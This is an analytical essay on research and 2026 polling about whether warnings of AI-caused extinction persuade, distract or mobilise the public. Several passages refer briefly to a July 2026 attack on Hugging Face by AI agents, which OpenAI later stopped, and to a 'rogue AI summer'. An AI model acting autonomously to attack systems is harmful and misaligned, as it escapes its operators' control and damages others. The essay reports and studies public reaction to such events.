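Alexander surveyed his readers again after a month. Their concern had risen by about 0.5 points on the day they read the warnings and had since fallen by about 0.2, so he estimated that around two-thirds of the effect remained. Every group that had read a warning was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group, although the effect of Cantor's essay had faded unusually fast.

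By one reader's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second, so over a third dropped out. The effect would look more durable than it was if people who had lost interest in AI risk were the least likely to come back, and more of them had read a warning than the placebo. Alexander hoped to try again after a year, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers told him they would remember.

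In early 2022 an interviewer also spoke individually with 97 AI researchers about the main arguments for risk. Five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is impressive for one conversation, but the researchers were answering a yes-or-no question from the person who had interviewed them, and a yes doesn't show which way their beliefs changed.

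For the other warnings, the Observatory, Field, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all took their last measurements on the day of the experiment. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Observatory didn't test this with its own participants. The lack of follow-up matters particularly for the claim about trusted outlets, because in Hovland and Weiss's experiment the advantage of a trusted source had vanished after four weeks.

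### Newcomers and experts

People who know little about AI risk seem easier to persuade. The pattern was strong at Harvard, but there was no comparison group. Some of it may be politeness, since people who have never thought about a number have no reason to defend it. In Alexander's experiment, which had a comparison group, the least informed readers changed their views only slightly more than the rest, and he didn't think the difference meant much.

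It is harder to generalise about experts, because the studies define them differently. The experts at Harvard said they knew the arguments for existential risk very well. Field's experts worked in or had studied machine learning. About two-thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem, but most didn't know more specialised ideas such as instrumental convergence. If such gaps were enough to make people persuadable, Field's readings should have changed many of their views, but he detected no clear change. However, his sample was small, and participants had less than five minutes of reading, compared with an hour with Soares. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people with technical knowledge resist even arguments they don't know well.

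There is better evidence about people who have already examined the arguments on both sides. By the end of the 2023 project, the sceptics and the worriers could summarise each other's arguments well, but their median estimates were still almost 20 percentage points apart. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers began with what has happened to less intelligent species when people arrived.

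## Do extinction warnings distract people or fail to move them to act

Critics make two complaints about extinction warnings that would apply even if the warnings persuaded people. One, called the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI does today. The other is that hearing about extinction doesn't get the public to act, a complaint made mostly by people who share the fear.

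### The case for distraction

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial criticizing such warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes it as saying that such narratives "are not constructive". That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against AI bias, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

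The worry that extinction warnings distract people is older than ChatGPT. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

Four researchers writing in the magazine Noema proposed that extinction warnings distract people because people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding how to use it. Both points are true, but they don't show which subject gets less attention as a result. Time spent on extinction might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI, and a frightening story about AI may make people more suspicious of all its uses.

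In a Clearer Thinking survey on 16 AI concerns, people who worried about one tended to worry about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The opposite pattern would be more likely if everyone had a fixed amount of worry to divide up. However, the survey compared different people, so it can't show how a new warning affects any one person's worries.

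### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, preregistered their predictions and tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

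In each study, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on either existential threats, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

Participants then rated possible effects of AI in up to three ways:

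- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it
- likelihood, meaning how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact, meaning how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The first study used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the second study and used all three questions in the third.

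The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
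| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
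| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings distracted people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, is the largest effect in the table and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was bigger and didn't find a similar fall. Its figures are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

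Hoes worded her claim more carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, than in the paper's title. She says in the announcement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, and the evidence supports that.

The announcement's title is harder to defend. Participants rated present harms higher on capability and likelihood, but biased systems already exist, so almost anyone would call bias more likely than extinction. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. This suggests that many of them weren't, or that they gave high scores to everything.

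The experiments also didn't test whether talk of bias or job losses draws concern away from extinction, which matters to campaigners who plan to start with everyday harms. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the results may not hold for people who follow the news for years.

### Legislators, funders and editors

Buolamwini's complaint was about money and lawmaking, so a survey of the public can't refute it. Respondents can give every risk the highest rating, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a topic.

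Events in 2023 give her complaint only limited support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Newspaper coverage of fraud and cheating also grew faster than coverage of existential risk.

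The best example on the other side is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies get enough attention.

None of this shows how much money and attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking what particular legislators and editors worked on before and after a prominent warning.

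Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of extinction forecasts, has said he was wrong to worry that extinction warnings would distract people. He had expected them to distract both individuals and the coalitions that lobby for laws, and he now thinks neither happened. His concession deserves some weight because he had found the distraction argument useful.

### Believing, ranking and acting

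*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that years of extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. Whether that is right depends on what a warning is supposed to achieve. It could persuade people, changing what they think is true. It could also raise the issue's salience, moving it up the list of problems they care about, or prompt them to act by writing to a politician, giving money or changing their vote.

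A message can persuade people, make an issue more salient to them or move them to act, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a woman reads an article and raises her estimate of extinction from 5% to 20%, then goes back to worrying about her rent. The article persuaded her, but AI is no more salient to her. Her neighbour's estimate was already 20% and stays there, but after a month of news about AI he ranks it among his top three issues. A third person, who hasn't thought much about AI, signs a petition because a friend asks her to.

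Most experiments on extinction warnings measure belief. At Harvard, for example, Kestin and Soares asked audience members about their views and priorities but didn't track what anyone did afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These findings are consistent, because people may report a worry when asked even if they haven't thought about it for weeks. Politicians have little to fear from voters who worry about AI but vote based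 on the cost of living. Lobbyists and officials have more influence over policy when the public isn't paying attention, and AI companies can afford to hire many lobbyists.

Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they have no obvious reason to play down warnings about it. But they work in campaigning and communications, and their paper recommends reaching audiences that Seismic itself identified.

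Their evidence that the warnings failed includes Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that his death made more people interested in regulation than the statement did. Search data is weak evidence about mobilisation, though, because people can email a senator without searching for "AI regulation".

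### Three proposed barriers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail to move people to act. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. This reason relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend their existing beliefs more strongly. In a typical experiment, psychologists ask people to write about dying and then to judge somebody who criticises their country.

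A 2010 review of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect. But in a project published in 2022, 17 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the classic findings with about 1,500 people. Some defenders of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. Even if the effect is real, harsher judgments of a critic don't show that people would ignore a warning.

The paper's own results also fit this explanation poorly. In its message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although both presumably make people think of mass death. The searches that followed Raine's suicide also count against the explanation, since a story about death attracted interest.

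The second proposed barrier, that people underestimate exponential growth, has better support. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was common for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans made a similar mistake about the spread of the coronavirus, and that correcting it with a good explanation increased support for social distancing.

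But a poor grasp of growth explains only why people might think superintelligence is far away. Someone who understands growth can still doubt that AI systems would have dangerous goals, and Soares says runaway self-improvement isn't central to his case anyway.

The third barrier is that extinction by AI is outside anyone's experience. The paper cites the self-reference effect, a finding about memory. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed that people remember a word better if they have just considered whether it describes them. This is weak evidence about what moves people to political action. David Sears and colleagues found in 1980 that Americans' personal stakes in issues such as unemployment and health insurance did little to predict which policies they supported.

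One of Seismic's own audience segments also suggests that personal relevance isn't necessary for action. The people it calls World Guardians feel that their jobs are fairly safe from AI and worry more about future generations, but they vote, sign petitions and want more regulation. The paper recommends them as one of the best audiences.

The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in communication about AI risk. The three ideas are plausible, and the one about exponential growth has the best support.

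### Fear and something to do about it

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, is more useful here. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a campus map with the health centre marked and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of the students who got a warning with the map and advice went for a vaccination, compared with about 3% of those who got only a warning. The more frightening booklets improved students' attitudes to vaccination but made little difference to how many went. Few students went if they got the map without a warning.

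In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of fear appeals with more than 27,000 participants. The appeals worked modestly on average, and worked better when they told people about an effective step they could take. The researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. This counts against the suggestion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that a movement built around catastrophic risk might be counterproductive. But a 2000 review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that people become most defensive when a message frightens them and leaves them feeling they can do little about the threat.

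Most fear-appeal studies are about personal health, where people can protect themselves directly, for example by getting vaccinated. Extinction warnings are at a disadvantage because one person's email to a senator has almost no effect on whether anybody builds superintelligence. Campaigners therefore have to convince people that many emails together would work.

Coxon suggested nothing that most of his readers could do, whereas the Siliconversations video told viewers exactly how to email their representatives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related complaint that the AI safety community raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition through which frightened and angry people could act. In *UK Compass*, a British opinion study that tested five policy messages, the strongest ones named who was responsible and what should be done.

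A useful experiment would randomly assign people to a message about extinction or about jobs, with or without a request to take a specific action, and count how many in each group took that action. If the extinction message prompted less action than the jobs message only when neither included a request, campaigners could keep warning about extinction and add a request.

### What the message test measured

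*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on 1,063 respondents in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents judged which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times, which was enough to rank all 18.

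Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

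The method forces people to choose between messages, so they can't give every message a high score. But because it only compares messages, it can't show how many people any of them would move to act. Some theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages would send everyone to a protest or none would send anyone. The test also asked people what they would do but didn't check whether they did it.

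Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A clumsy message could also have lowered the score for existential risk, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the theme ranked low in so many groups.

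The result for jobs is less useful than it looks, because people who find a message about jobs compelling may respond by signing up for a course instead of taking political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Extinction also ranked last in a British trial. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes the randomised trial, which the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition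 for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm led them to sign.

Extinction was the weakest of the themes in both tests, which were run in different countries with different methods. Their results on jobs conflicted, so the advice not to lead with extinction is better supported than the advice to lead with jobs.

The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than travelling to London for a protest. But the people in Pennsylvania had a specific project to oppose and a local authority that could refuse it, and campaigners against superintelligence rarely have either.

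Both of those tests took place before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. In late July, the researchers cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, they replaced the warnings with the story of the attack, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them.

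This suggests that part of the problem was the lack of a real example. However, Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it also made other changes, such as admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction. The summary describes the effect as "sizable" without giving a figure. Focus groups are also too small and unrepresentative to show how the public would react.

### Whether the support carries over

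*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should keep extinction in mind, but it predicts that public anger over everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce the largest risks. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, for example, politicians might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits, protect whistleblowers and pay for the damage they cause. Regulators could then use the same powers against more dangerous systems.

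This has some precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, a campaign about children and social media helped produce the Online Safety Act. The government later extended the Act to AI chatbots, though the original campaign was not about them.

Engagious offers some support too. In its first round, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", all of which bear on loss of control. So people can support some of the relevant policies without fearing extinction. But a kill switch doesn't affect voters until somebody uses it, whereas a halt to AI development might deprive them of better medicines or higher pensions. Support for a kill switch is therefore weak evidence that they would accept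 a halt.

Support for action on one harm can also end once that harm is addressed. A town that opposes a data centre because of its water use may welcome one that recycles its water, and a developer refused by one county can build in the next. Parents may be satisfied once chatbots check their users' ages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that campaigns could stall at such narrow fixes. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm requires different methods from testing whether a model hides its abilities, so a regulator set up for the first job may lack the staff for the second.

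Polls that combine several harms can hide this problem. In one that the Future of Life Institute published with its declaration, 80% of American voters preferred a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, and 10% preferred fast progress with few heavy rules. But the first option also included protecting children, relationships and privacy, and holding companies accountable. A parent who cares only about chatbots could therefore choose it, just as she could sign the declaration. Pollsters could ask her whether she would still support limits on the most powerful AI systems if chatbots were safe for her children.

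## What polls show, and whether the warnings moved opinion

Polls are better evidence of what the public believes than of why, because pollsters, unlike researchers who run experiments, don't know which warnings, if any, each person has seen. Most of the recent polls that ask about AI and extinction cover the United States.

### Naming AI without a prompt

The most useful survey series is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which was online by 30 August 2026. It tracks unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI as an extinction risk when the question doesn't mention AI. For each survey, the Observatory asked 300 American adults recruited on Prolific to list three events, most probable first, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counted "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

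| Survey | Share who named AI |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

With only 300 people per survey, chance accounts for some of the movement. The standard error of the latest rise is

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either side of 10, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The rise since 2022 is much more secure, at 27 points give or take 6.

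The Observatory's full title also includes the claim that "the curve is steepening", which is harder to show. Awareness rose by 0.45 points a month from April 2024 to December 2025, then by about 1.25 points a month if the last survey took place in August. The 95% interval for the difference between those rates runs from −0.3 to 1.9 points a month, so the pace may not have changed. The Observatory calls this claim more speculative.

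These intervals don't account for any bias in the panel. The liberal lean of Prolific's users matters more now than in 2022. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and 61% were in 2026, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A panel with too many liberals will therefore exaggerate the national rise.

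The three-item list also misses some people who fear AI, because someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic counts as unaware. As memories of Covid-19 fade, AI could replace pandemics on some lists without anyone becoming more afraid of it. Readers could check this if the Observatory published how often people named each of the other events. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% isn't "a very meaningful number" by itself.

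### What people say when asked

In at least four polls from 2026, the pollsters themselves brought up extinction or human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports one that the magazine The Argument ran before the summer's incidents. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll that the London firm Public First carried out in the week after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports the third, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the fourth, an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

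| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
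| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, or half of them for some questions | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The ABC poll has one of the better samples because Ipsos used a panel it recruits at random, which people can't sign up for themselves.

Politico's question could produce a headline of 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers a journalist counts. Politico chose the last, and Common Dreams quotes its summary that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is accurate, but it groups people who see a moderate risk with people who think humanity's destruction is nearly certain.

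The Observatory's 34% and Quinnipiac's 73% can both be right because they measure different things. A man might list nuclear war, climate change and an asteroid when the Observatory asks what might end humanity, then answer "somewhat" when Quinnipiac asks how concerned he is that AI could threaten human survival, because the idea sounds plausible once somebody raises it. He would count towards Quinnipiac's 73% but not the Observatory's 34%. A real change in opinion may also explain part of the gap, since the Observatory published its figure before Coxon's resignation and Quinnipiac published its poll afterwards.

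WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said, when asked, that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. People agree more readily that something could happen someday than that it concerns them, so the two surveys don't show that worry stayed level. But around three-quarters of voters already accepted the possibility two years before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, so later campaigns can claim little credit for that figure.

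### Which danger people have in mind

Soares and Yampolskiy mainly warn about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, rather than people misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

That result is disappointing for anyone trying to explain loss of control, especially so soon after the Hugging Face attack. But people could choose only one answer, so the 33% includes only those who put autonomous AI first, and someone who chose misuse may fear autonomous AI nearly as much. The share who fear it is larger. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Without earlier results for the same question, nobody can tell whether the 33% had been rising.

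A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC looks more encouraging for the campaigners. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten of the 2,140 adults surveyed on 24–28 September wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Members of both parties largely agreed. However, "human control" might mean being able to shut down a superintelligence or having a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis. About as many people wanted protecting workers to be a high priority.

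In the ABC poll, too, more respondents saw a high risk of familiar dangers than of extinction. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of it leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it and 54% of it increasing inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. The item on decisions resembles the gradual loss of control that the Czech researcher describes, but a parent worried about children relying on AI for homework could also have agreed with it.

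In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". One man's remark is weak evidence of what the public thinks, but someone who pictures the danger as he does could give a pollster every answer Soares hopes for without having heard Soares's argument. Pollsters could find out how common this is by asking people how AI might cause human extinction, then counting the answers that mention goals nobody intended or a system that avoids shutdown.

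### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Support for restraining AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour of a pause among 1,509 adults in summer 2025. A year later, Politico found 48% support. Cumhuriyet's Turkish-language report *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* describes Politico's options more fully than The Blaze does. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures, which come from an online poll of 1,277 adults.

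| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue because advanced AI could bring major benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
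| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | One of four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Differences in wording may explain some or all of the 19-point drop in support for a pause between the first two polls. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause and didn't mention any drawbacks. Politico reminded people of the benefits they might lose.

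Of these, Quinnipiac's "stop" option, which 30% chose, is closest to the halt MIRI requests. Even that figure may overstate agreement with MIRI, because people could choose "stop" while expecting a safety review to take six months. None of the four questions, as these sources report them, mentioned the enforcement a worldwide halt would need or what governments should do if a country refused to join.

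People do say they would accept some trade-offs for safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But this preference predates the summer's events. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

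Politico also asked its question about a pause in five other countries. In all six, a pause was more popular than carrying on, which 30% to 40% preferred. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says that majorities wanted a pause, but the figures it gives range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

### How AI ranks against other issues

The Argument's poll shows that expecting extinction can have little effect on people's priorities. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high.

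That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought AI would probably end humanity and made it a top issue. They are roughly one in 14 of the 27% who held that belief, or 7%, which is hardly more than the 6% among all voters. The 7% is approximate because of rounding, but the gap is small either way. Either these voters thought politicians could do nothing about it, or many of them didn't hold the belief very seriously. The second possibility is a reason to be cautious about the 17% who told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

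AI may have become more important to voters after June, but it did not dominate the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Head Topics' *Exit Polls Reveal Economy And Affordability Driven Democratic Victory*, 39% of voters called the economy the most important issue, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, leaving at most 15% for all other issues combined.

AI affected the election most visibly through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built nearby. But voters could call any number of issues major, and according to Head Topics, more of them chose affordability (89%) and the war with Iran (74%) than data centres (56%).

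Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls opposition to data centres and fear of extinction "two distinct channels of opposition" to AI. The two overlap somewhat. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are the ones who oppose local data centres. But a candidate can win those voters by promising to block a data centre, without taking a position on superintelligence.

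### What could have caused the rise

Coxon can't have caused the rise to 34%, because the Observatory published that figure before he resigned. The Observatory suspects the rise was caused by faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer". The Hugging Face attack came between its last two surveys, so it is a plausible cause, but most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. The attack could still have contributed, because a 10-point rise needs only about one person in ten to change their list. New models and a backlash against data centres in the eight months between the surveys could also have contributed.

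General dislike of AI fits the timing less well. The table follows three questions that pollsters repeated.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory: names AI as an extinction risk | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (summer 2026) |

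The two earlier Quinnipiac figures come from The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Dislike had grown a lot by March and then levelled off. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance, which can account for a change of about four points if the August sample was a similar size. Demand for regulation was also high early on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in the ABC poll in October, two-thirds said it was not doing enough.

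If dislike of AI held steady while more people named it as an extinction risk, something more specific probably caused that increase. This is some evidence that warnings, incidents or more capable systems played a part. It isn't conclusive, because the Observatory ran no survey between December and the summer. Much of the increase it recorded could have come before March, when dislike may still have been growing.

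The same figures count against stronger claims about the warnings' effect, because the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives hardly changed between March and the end of September. During those months, agents attacked Hugging Face, Coxon's posts spread around the world, and the heads of the biggest AI companies asked for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the slowdown. People may have become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about the AI they use every day.

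Many people at least found the warnings credible. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% called such statements marketing, according to Cumhuriyet. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These findings are compatible, since people may distrust executives' motives and still believe their fear is real.

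Party politics may explain some of the change that YouGov found. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. In between, Trump returned to office and backed rapid AI development. Some liberals may have grown more worried about AI because they associate it with him.

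Yudkowsky and Soares also took the argument about loss of control to Bannon's audience, so it would be surprising if it persuaded only liberals. The figure for conservatives may have stayed level because the warnings made some more worried while Trump reassured others. The party gap also varies by question. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while in the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

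To separate the causes, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions every few weeks, along with what they had read or heard about AI. If warnings matter most, concern should jump in the days after a prominent one, mainly among people who came across it. If incidents matter more, fear of autonomous AI should grow faster than fear of misuse, and Quinnipiac could check this by repeating its question. If more capable systems are the cause, concern should rise more slowly and change most among people who use the newest models. If dislike of the companies is the cause, fear of extinction should rise and fall with anger about jobs and data centres.

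Even then, the effects of warnings and incidents on opinion would be hard to separate, because researchers cite incidents in their warnings and journalists ask the same researchers to explain each new incident. An experiment could separate them by randomly giving people an account of the Hugging Face attack, a researcher's warning that doesn't mention it, or both.

Annenberg has already collected a good baseline. It put its core AI questions to a probability-based panel in February and March 2026 and, according to its August topline report, asked them again from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended on the day OpenAI began to stop the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, so a third round could show how opinion changed after the public learned of the attack. To separate the attack's effect from Coxon's, Annenberg would also have to ask people which of the two they had heard about.

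## Objections to the warnings and the people who give them

In Politico's September poll, 26% of respondents dismissed AI executives' talk of AI destroying humanity as marketing, and several well-known critics agree. Critics also object to the scenarios themselves and to the movement that spread them, including its confidence, its funding and its effect on frightened people. Most of these objections are about the speakers, who can still be right about AI even if they have bad motives or odd associates.

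### Vague scenarios and exact percentages

Stuart Geiger, who studies data ethics at the University of California, San Diego, said in KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?* that people who predict extinction are often "not very specific" about how it would happen. He thinks anyone who puts a number on the risk may be telling a science fiction story. He doesn't call extinction impossible, but he worries more about a nuclear plant operator who holds a phone up to the control panel and asks a chatbot what is going on.

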